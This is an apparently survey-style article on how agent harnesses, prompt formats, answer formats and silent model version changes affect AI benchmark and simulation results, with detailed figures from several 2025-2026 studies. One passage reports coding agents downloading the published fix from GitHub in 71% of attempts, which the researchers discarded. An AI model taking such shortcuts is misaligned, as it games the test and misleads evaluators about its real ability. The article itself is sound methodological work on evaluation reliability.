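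How an evaluation grades unfinished attempts can change which harness scores higher. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 under their developers' own harnesses and under deepagents, which works with any provider. Arjmandi stopped each attempt after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed. With Opus, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts, 11 of which had already produced a correct solution, while Anthropic's harness reached it in one. Deepagents scored 50.0% and Anthropic's harness 48.8%. If Arjmandi had counted timeouts as failures, as an early planning document proposed, deepagents would have scored 43%, more than five points below Anthropic's harness.

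The computer that runs the agent's commands also affects scores. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between its most and least generous machine setups (p < 0.01). The company tried six setups, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious failures, such as the system killing an attempt after a brief spike in memory use. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before, so the added resources made the test easier.

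Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each attempt at a task and a higher limit at which the system kills the attempt. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. The maintainers require new runs whenever they change the resources.

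Network access can invalidate a test. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet.

### Swapping whole harnesses

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The largest gap between harnesses, 8 points, is only four tasks. Token use differed far more. With Qwen, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many.

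The size of that token gap is doubtful. The published figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that sends instructions and history to the model each time. Goose reports a single total, and its counter may well omit repeated input. Vats and Golev note that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. Arjmandi's software had a similar problem, counting some stored input twice for deepagents. His first manuscript put deepagents' cost per solved task on Opus at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness, which he later corrected to between 1.3 and 1.6 times. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's own token counts and found that the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model.

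Liu and Han found that no harness consistently had the highest pass rate. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. They also show that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. When Liu and Han ran everything again, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. No difference was significant when both runs were combined.

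A harness can have real effects on different kinds of task that cancel out in the average. In Arjmandi's comparison on Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness trailed by 1.25 points over all 80 tasks. It was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from private code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and the 95% interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its results don't help test the pattern. The biology company LatchBio reports another reversal on Opus 4.8 in *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks*. The open-source harness Pi led Claude Code by 4.6 points on short tasks and trailed by 4.8 on long ones, but gaps of that size could be due to chance.

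Averaging over models can also hide model-harness interactions, which are harness effects that differ in size or direction from one model to another. The clearest case is in the ten-run coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues. At the models' usual temperatures, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and lowered Devstral-2's by 28.6, far more than variation between reruns can explain.

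The result was just as striking on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on many benchmarks, had tested all models with its own harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried four of them in Claude Code, and the team published the comparison in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

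| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists one run for each of these results. When the harness changed, Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks, a difference that a rerun could produce, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, raising its score from 42% to 78%. The team later raised the 78% to 95% by correcting grading errors, so that second increase isn't an effect of the harness.

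### When the harness matters

The team guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered Opus 4.5.

Evidence is mixed on whether models do better in the harness they were trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another. But DeepSWE-preview, which its developers trained in R2E-Gym, gained only 3 points from that harness in the coding study, less than the same model gained before that training. Models don't reliably do better in their developers' own harnesses either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The evaluation group METR (2026) compared developers' harnesses with its own by time horizon, the length of task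 a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's harness, beat METR's more elaborate one in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was significant.

Recent benchmarks still report large gaps between harnesses. In *EverydayBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 everyday digital tasks with Codex and between 10 and 17 with three other harnesses. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks agents to build 17 programs from scratch, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 15 with one harness and 12 with another. *Zero2Repo* notes that its gaps reflect both harness effects and variation between runs.

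Harnesses may differ little until one of them hinders the model, which would explain most of these results. A harness may run out of context, drop a cut-off reply, lack a tool the model expects or give unhelpful instructions. The code connecting a harness to a benchmark can also hinder the model. Liu and Han cite another group's harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

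Longer tasks give such faults more chances to occur. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by under 2 on the rest. Length alone doesn't produce a gap, though, since METR's tests include long tasks and showed no clear difference between harnesses.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding. Ana and Ben's five-round game is unlikely to fill a modern context window, so context trimming probably doesn't explain their disagreement, but a limit on reply length or a rule for unreadable answers could.

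### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that evaluators cannot validly compare models on long tasks without disclosing the harness. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model and the harness produce every agent score together, but leaderboards credit the model.
2. An agent is a feedback loop. The harness decides what the model receives and what happens after an error, so reliability over many steps depends on the harness, and a better model cannot make up for a bad one.
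3. On long tasks, scores of similarly strong models therefore often vary as much between harnesses as between models, or more. This is the Binding Constraint Thesis.
4. Harness effects differ between models, so changing the harness can reverse a ranking.

Nobody in these studies disputes that the score depends on both the model and the harness. The feedback-loop argument holds for some failures. With a 32,000-token window and no trimming, Fan and colleagues' largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified and the smallest solved 9.4%, so using a much bigger model didn't help. But stronger models can do without other parts of a harness. The largest model didn't need the written plan that helped the smallest, and Opus 5.5 did as well in mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool and no trimming, as it did in Claude Code.

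To test the thesis, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses of their own, twice each, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

If *B*(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, the two quantities to compare are

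- HV(*M*) = the variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over harnesses, for one model
- MV(*H*) = the variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over models, for one harness

Harness variance (HV) averages 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average model variance (MV) of 2.37. The ten-point average rise from the minimal to the full harness is too big to be chance. However, the ratio depends heavily on the team's choice of three models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate.

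The differences between the models may be entirely noise. If runs vary as much as in the ten-run coding study, three identical models would show an average MV of about 3.7, which is more than the team observed. The ranking reversals are also weak evidence. Six of the nine possible comparisons reversed, the most that a three-by-three grid allows, but if the models were equally good and each harness ranked them at random, six would still reverse about 47% of the time. The coding study's ten-run results are much better evidence that harness effects differ between models.

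Zhang and colleagues also cite public leaderboards, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. According to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, the coding-tool company Augment Code ran the same model in Claude Code, Cursor and its own product under one shared setup, and all three scored between 49.75% and 51.80%. The two evaluators' Claude Code scores therefore differ by at least 3.6 points, more than the range of about 2 points across Augment's three harnesses.

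Other data count against the thesis. Liu and Han report that in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This doesn't refute the thesis, which covers only models of similar strength. But selecting models with similar scores makes the variation between them small from the start. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of similar strength that is independent of the harness, which makes the thesis hard to test.

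OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below mini-SWE-agent with one model and 14 points above it with another, which is reason enough to name the harness beside every score.

### One standard harness or each model's best

Evaluators who disclose their harness still have to choose between testing every model in the same harness and testing each model in the one that suits it best.

A standard harness makes differences in scores easier to interpret because only the model changes, but it may suit some models better than others. Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent (42% against 51%) but higher in Claude Code (78% against 42%). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had assumed that one harness would work for all models, but after this result they began to consider choosing harnesses to suit particular models.

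Epoch AI argues that evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that current models can do, even though this makes results somewhat less reproducible. These products change constantly, and Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses receive more than two updates a day. Reporting the best score from several harnesses also favors lucky runs. If three equally good harnesses each get one run on 50 tasks, and runs vary as much as in the coding study, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

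METR uses its own general harnesses for most measurements and occasionally checks them against the developers' products. Zhang and colleagues propose a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. Rerunning each combination once, in line with Liu and Han's advice, would bring the minimum to eight runs.

The Open Agent Leaderboard, launched in May 2026, scores whole agents rather than isolating the model. It reports quality and cost on six benchmarks, and its public data file has a row for each combination of agent, model and benchmark. Readers can compare harnesses on the same model, or models on the same harness, wherever the file contains the combinations they need.

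## Experiments that change only the wording or format of prompts

Two people can use the same tools, control loop and stopping rule but write different prompts, and the differences often look too small to report. A few groups have tested the effect of such differences by rewriting a prompt and changing nothing else. The rewrite had almost no effect on some models, but with others, agents that had nearly always cooperated mostly defected.

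### One persona in three formats

A persona is the part of a prompt that tells the model what sort of character to play. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table. The persona is a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. Two copies of a model with the same persona played each other in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the team ran 30 games per condition.

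Changing the paragraph in the prompt to a list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures come from a paper published in May. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which the same team published in October, gives fuller and slightly different figures. The table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points.

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
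|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its decisions with the paragraph, 23% with the list and 97% with the table. The 95% interval for the drop from paragraph to list is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance does not explain the drop.

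The paragraph and the list differ slightly in content, since staying competitive is an afterthought in the paragraph and a separate instruction in the list. But the list and the table contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still behaved very differently with the list than with the table, so layout matters for them. Gemini's results were the same for both, so in its case the wording may be the cause. The 1-point figure understates how much DeepSeek varied, since the table lowered its cooperation by nearly 8 points.

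If the program could not read a reply, it asked once more and recorded a defection if the second reply was also unreadable. A similar rule misled Pechon-Elkins and Chun. Unreadable replies could therefore account for some of the drop, but probably not most of it, because every condition asked for the same short output. The team marked each unreadable reply in its logs, so anyone with the public data can check.

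Ye and colleagues also kept the paragraph persona and reworded the rules of the game. One version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. Another presents cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, which is wrong about this game: a defector always earns at least 1 point, while a cooperator can earn 0. The largest gap between any two wordings was 19 points in GPT-5.2, 9 in Gemini and DeepSeek, and 3 in Claude. (Gemini's was not statistically significant.)

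The format in which agents saw the history of play mattered less. Switching between a table and sentences, or adding or removing summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most 6 points in GPT-5.2, 3 in Claude and 1 in DeepSeek. Gemini's largest gap was 14 points. This was again not significant, but a gap that large does not show that the format has no effect.

The October figures also allow an unplanned comparison between two experiments with the same model, persona and payoffs. GPT-5.2 with the paragraph persona cooperated 98% of the time in the persona experiment. In the rules experiment, it cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the standard wording, because the moral wording raised the rate by 19.3 points. The gap of at least 17 points probably comes from another small difference in the prompts. The standard rules tell the agent to maximise its total points, while the general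 template asks it to choose a "reasonable action".

If Ana wrote a persona as a paragraph and Ben wrote his as a list, that difference alone could produce their 31-point gap in three of these four models. All four models date from 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Whether interaction magnifies the difference

Ye and colleagues describe these results as a butterfly effect, in which a small difference grows as the agents respond to each other. Suppose two agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. If each has a 1% chance of defecting unprovoked in any round, they cooperate in about 91% of decisions over ten rounds. If a new format raises that chance to 10%, they cooperate in about 42%. Cooperation would fall only from 99% to 90% if the agents ignored each other, so feedback here turns a 9-point drop into a 49-point drop.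 Feedback can also shrink a difference, for example if agents with either persona soon settle into cooperation.

The 76-point gap does not show that any of this happened, because a model that defects more whenever its persona is a list would produce the same gap. To separate the two explanations, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four scripts: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies the opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, the change from paragraph to list moved cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and 75 points against another agent. The effect was also larger against another agent for Claude (32 points against the scripts, 78 against an agent) and Gemini (7 and 36), but smaller for DeepSeek (10 and 1).

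The team made 12 such comparisons of formats, rules and histories in each of four models. Of the 48 results, 9 show a larger effect between agents than against scripts, 15 a smaller one and 24 no detectable difference, so interaction between agents does not generally amplify these effects.

The comparison also changes more than the interaction. When two agents play each other, both get the new persona. The team also tells each agent whether its opponent follows a fixed policy or is a model with the same kind of prompt.

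GPT-5.2's games with the table persona suggest that the description of the opponent matters a lot. Against the script that always cooperates, a player earns between 3 and 5 points per round. In the May data, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the paragraph persona. This is the largest gap possible, so it must have defected every time with the table persona. Yet in October, two agents with the table persona cooperated 97% of the time. Even if all their defections came in round one, at most 30% of their first moves were defections, compared with essentially all of them against the script. Players make their first move before seeing any of their opponent's moves, so this difference cannot come from interaction and probably comes from the description of the opponent.

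A cleaner test would describe the opponent in the same words throughout, change only one agent's persona, and compare the results round by round. The data so far show that single models are very sensitive to format, and that the setting changes how sensitive they are. It is still unclear how much the interaction between agents adds to this sensitivity.

### An echo chamber, simulated twice

Both papers also simulate a social network in which a hundred agents post, repost and reply for 15 rounds. Each agent has a fixed opinion on regulating AI and sees only its neighbours' recent posts. The main measure, assortativity, is 0 if agents interact regardless of opinion and 1 if they interact only with their own side.

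In the October experiments with GPT-5.2, rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194. Across the two formats, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement would also occur between two runs with identical profiles. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prose had the opposite effect on who interacted with whom, raising the share of same-side interactions by 7 points.

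Most of the May experiments changed the simulated network rather than the wording. When Ye and colleagues connected slightly more agents to like-minded neighbours, GPT-5.2's final assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.247, and a further increase in these connections raised it to 0.287. The share of same-side interactions rose from 46% to 54%, crossing the 50% threshold the team uses to define an echo chamber. That threshold is questionable because there are three opinion groups. The two published measures imply that random mixing would give about 37%, so the agents were already favouring their own side at 46%. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation rather than opponents raised the same-side share from 69% to 76%.

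Two results changed between the May and October papers, although the same team apparently reran the same settings on a model with the same name. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, a significant increase, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the larger feed raised it by only 0.001, and more frequent activity raised it by a highly significant 0.068. The stricter statistics used in October cannot fully explain this reversal in which setting matters, because the estimates themselves changed.

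### A scaffold effect that was mostly missing answer options

Gringras (2026) set out to study prompting scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* but ended up studying answer formats. The study put 2,617 questions to six models in four setups, producing 62,808 replies, and analysed 60,112 of them. The excluded replies included 2,000 that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions test social bias (the BBQ benchmark), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and whether models refuse the right requests.

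In the first setup, the model answered each question directly. The second, ReAct, let it reason and call simple tools, and the third added a critic. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct answers, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

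Gringras logged what each call received and found that the multiple-choice options had almost always disappeared before the question reached the workers. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen. Because of this change in format, the results do not establish that delegating work makes models less safe.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 bias and misconception questions. Together, five models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 with direct questions, 681 with map-reduce and 784 with map-reduce plus the options. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share ranged from 91% in Claude Opus 4.6 to zero in Llama 4 Maverick. The original forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, goes further and concludes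 that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The later paper is rightly more careful. The added text also told workers to consider the options, so even the 60% may not be purely an effect of format.

A further experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions in five models. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
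|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Code graded the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the open ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and grader. The BBQ gap was 16 points in the forum post, which reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0%, but only 5 points in the revised paper.

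Map-reduce changed the five-model average on sycophancy by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's opinions. They did so on 50% of the questions with Opus and 26% with Llama, and the final answers were more sycophantic in those cases. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. Llama's gain may also be less meaningful than it looks, because a model that starts at 11% can improve just by answering more randomly.

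The study also isolates the effect of wording more cleanly, by running the same chain of four calls with different instructions. Neutral instructions changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2 points in Opus 4.6 and 22 in Mistral Large 2, because the models began to answer that the passage didn't contain the answer even when it did. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 19 points.

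### What preregistration and a specification curve contributed

Gringras preregistered the main experiment, publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Several predictions failed. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. Safety was expected to fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it fell only with map-reduce. The critic was expected to make models refuse more harmless requests. The forum post reports that these refusals decreased, while the revised paper reports a small, non-significant increase. Because the predictions were public, nobody could later present the surprises as expected.

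The plan also specified in advance that an effect within 2 points in either direction would count as negligible. An interval entirely within that margin is evidence that the effect is small, whereas a non-significant difference may only mean that a study had too little data. ReAct passed this test, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to −0.3 points. However, the result is less informative because only 24% of the ReAct attempts used a tool. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, as it did without a scaffold.

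Gringras lists the study's departures from its preregistered plan, which include a different statistical model, a sixth language model and, by mistake, half the intended reply limit for the scaffolds. The original "sycophancy" questions turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced them in an addendum and used them as the control test of facts about AI.

A specification curve shows how a result varies with choices in the analysis. The analyst runs every combination of defensible options and looks at the spread of results. Three choices (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers) gave 18 combinations, and the effect of map-reduce was significant in all of them. A larger, exploratory curve had 384 combinations. The critic significantly improved safety in 74% of those, although the main analysis found a decrease of 0.8 points, so someone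 who ran only one analysis could have reported either result in good faith.

All 18 analyses reuse the same replies, so their agreement does not amount to 18 independent confirmations. Neither method protects against scoring bugs. In a side test, faulty code for extracting multiple-choice answers produced a false gap of 48 points. The scores looked plausible, but according to the forum post, reading the raw replies next to them revealed the bug.

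### Twenty-six rewordings on a small budget

Testing how a prompt's wording affects results requires new runs, because a specification curve cannot show it. A small team ran such a test for about $80 in a five-day project at the end of a training course. They had a model write 26 variations of seven prompts, from typos to changes of tone, and ran them on 14 models in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They expected larger models to vary less across wordings and deeper rewrites to have larger effects, but found neither pattern. The clearest pattern was that hypothetical questions made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

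The design made noisy results likely. In the honesty and persuasion tests, each model gave only eight pass-or-fail answers per variation (two prompts, four attempts each). For a model that passes about half the time, the standard error is 18 percentage points, enough to hide most plausible effects. The project also covered 1,092 combinations of variation, model and test, and about 55 of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The project is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect, though a joint exercise by government AI institutes also found no clear effect from varying agents' prompts.

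### How broad a claim can be

Sensitivity to format is not necessarily a flaw in a test. If GPT-5.2 cooperates 98% of the time when its persona is written as a paragraph and 23% when it is written as a list, both figures may be accurate, and a company that writes its personas as lists needs the second. Gringras similarly notes that anyone who runs these models on these benchmarks with map-reduce will see lower scores, whatever the cause. Ye and colleagues address a related objection, that every empirical method is sensitive to something, and reply that other fields have developed standard checks for such sensitivity.

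The objection is a good defence of each measurement, but not of a general claim such as "GPT-5.2 is cooperative". That claim covers many possible prompts, so prompts play the same role as tasks in a benchmark, and running more games with one prompt doesn't support it any better. The average over the three formats is 73%, which doesn't describe any of them. With only three values this far apart, a 95% interval for the average over all possible formats would run from 0% to 100%. The team replies that a claim should be no broader than the variations under which it has held. The paragraph result therefore supports a claim only about GPT-5.2 with that paragraph, in that game.

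To help researchers choose what to vary, Ye and colleagues propose a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It lists eight kinds of change to the simulation itself, such as to the model, memory length or network, and five that affect only the presentation: layout, the order and placement of instructions, wording, the display of past events and the sequence of interactions. Because no study can test them all, the team advises starting with the change that could most easily produce the claimed result by itself, trying more than two variants and using several model families. Exploratory findings need only modest checks, explanations of why something happens need more, and policy advice needs the most. An accompanying "audit card" is a form for reporting the outcome.

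The hardest step is deciding which prompt changes should matter. Ye and colleagues count moral language as part of the social situation and layout as irrelevant, so sensitivity to moral language narrows a claim about cooperation, while sensitivity to layout undermines it. They ask researchers to decide this before seeing the results, because a researcher who decided afterward could explain away almost any result. They did not preregister their own two case studies.

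A volunteer who can run 30 games would learn more from ten in each of three prompt formats than from 30 in one. Judging by the published interval, ten games with the paragraph and ten with the list would have been plenty to reveal GPT-5.2's 75-point drop.

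## Observations of models that change under the same name

Evaluators control their own prompts and harness, but the company that runs a commercial model can change it between experiments. If Ana played her games in March and Ben played his in June, identical programs could have called different models. Version drift occurs when a company keeps a model's name but points it to a different version (a moved alias) or changes how it serves the same version (a serving change). Evaluators face similar problems when they switch hosts or when a company retires a version.

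| Change | Weights | What a rerun gets |
|---|---|---|
| The company points an alias at a new version | Different | Replies from another model |
| The company changes its servers or introduces a bug | The same | Replies that may differ, sometimes only for some requests |
| The evaluator uses another host of an open-weight model | Nominally the same | Replies shaped by that host's software and settings |
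| The company retires the version | Unavailable | An error, or replies from a replacement |

### What a model name guarantees

An alias is a name for whichever model version the company currently assigns to it. Google reassigns names ending in "latest" with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. It switched gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so people who used the name before and after the May switch tested different models.

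A specific version name is safer. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID keeps the same weights for as long as it exists. Older IDs contain a date, and their undated short forms are aliases. IDs since the 4.6 generation have no date, so they are easy to mistake for aliases, but each still refers to one fixed version. The promise doesn't extend to names inside products, such as "opus" in Claude Code.

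Google's version names are less dependable. Google says its stable models "usually don't change", but since October 8, 2026, it has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who now reruns an August experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash under the exact original model name will get results from a different model, without an error.

Requests to retired Anthropic and OpenAI models fail, which at least makes the problem visible. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but preview models may get about two weeks. It is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, but is giving only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

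Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. According to the dates in its *Model deprecations*, three of the four Claude models in the December 2025 CORE-Bench comparison are no longer available on Anthropic's own service, and the fourth, Opus 4.5, will be retired on January 22, 2027. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so a version may remain available there a little longer. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models prevents researchers from using them in comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but has set no date.

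An experiment can become impossible for new teams to reproduce before the model is retired. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Ye and colleagues can presumably still rerun their persona experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a team new to the model cannot.

### How much a new version can change the results

Interest in the problem grew in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Between the two versions, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

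The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study by Chen and colleagues partly measured formatting. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test script tried to run the marks along with the code, without checking whether the code itself was correct. All the numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model could score nearly 100% by always answering "prime". The March version mostly answered "prime", while the June version mostly answered "not prime". After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, the drop in accuracy was from 84% to 51%. The change in behaviour would have broken any program that expected bare code, but it was weak evidence of lost ability.

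In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) looked for similar changes in agents. They collected about 71,000 forum posts from Reddit and Moltbook, another discussion site, each with a comment that challenged the post. The agent could answer the challenge substantively, acknowledge it briefly or decline to respond.

In Claude Code, the alias "opus" pointed to Opus 4.6 at the time of the test. On posts from r/buildapc, a community for people who build their own computers, the agent declined to respond to 32% of challenges under the alias and 7% when the team requested Opus 4.7 by name. The paper attributes the difference to a silent version change.

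The evidence for that reading is weak. The 32% comes from only 40 posts, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap from 7%, but the version may not be the cause. In an appendix, the team attributed about 2.5 points of the gap to the version, 10 to Claude Code's default instructions and 12.5 to the rest of its harness. Out of 40 posts, those shares equal one, four and five posts.

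The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which both versions supposedly ran in the same harness with the same instructions. Opus 4.7 declined about as often without Claude Code (8%) as with it. Both results could be true if Claude Code makes Opus 4.6 decline more often and doesn't affect Opus 4.7, but 40 posts are too few to establish that.

The gap disappeared on two Moltbook communities. These comparisons also used 40 posts per version, and the paper gives a margin of 10 points for one of them, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

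The study's comparison of two OpenAI models is much stronger, with 2,700 posts per model and no agent harness. GPT-5.5 declined 27.9 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 across nine communities. The gap was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts but only 3.3 on r/buildapc, so a test on r/buildapc alone could have missed almost all of the change. The paper also cites the 27.9 points as a separate replication, but the margins of error suggest that both figures come from the same data. The result does not show drift, because the two models have different names, but it does show how much could change if an alias moved from one to the other.

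The prompt in these comparisons asked what the original poster would probably write back, with "no response" as an option if a typical user would stay silent. The rates of "declining" therefore measure the models' predictions about forum users at least as much as their own willingness to engage.

### Faults in serving

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under an existing model ID, with minor effects on replies.

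Bugs can degrade a model's output while its name stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 replies from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and became more widespread in the last week. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. It also affected Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports three bugs in total. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

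A fault that affects 16% of requests can affect nearly every attempt at an agent test, because each attempt makes many requests. One of Ana's games takes 30 requests if each agent sends its message and its choices separately. If each request had an independent 16% chance of hitting the fault, 99.5% of games would contain at least one bad reply. If all requests from one user went to the same server instead, some games would be badly affected and others not at all. In either case, Ana could not have known about the fault at the time, but if she had recorded the date of each run, she could now check it against the incident report.

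In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained for six weeks about declining quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the decline to three changes to the product, which reached different users at different times. The model's weights and the API were unaffected, so an evaluator with a separate harness would have noticed nothing, while one who used Claude Code could have attributed the decline to the model.

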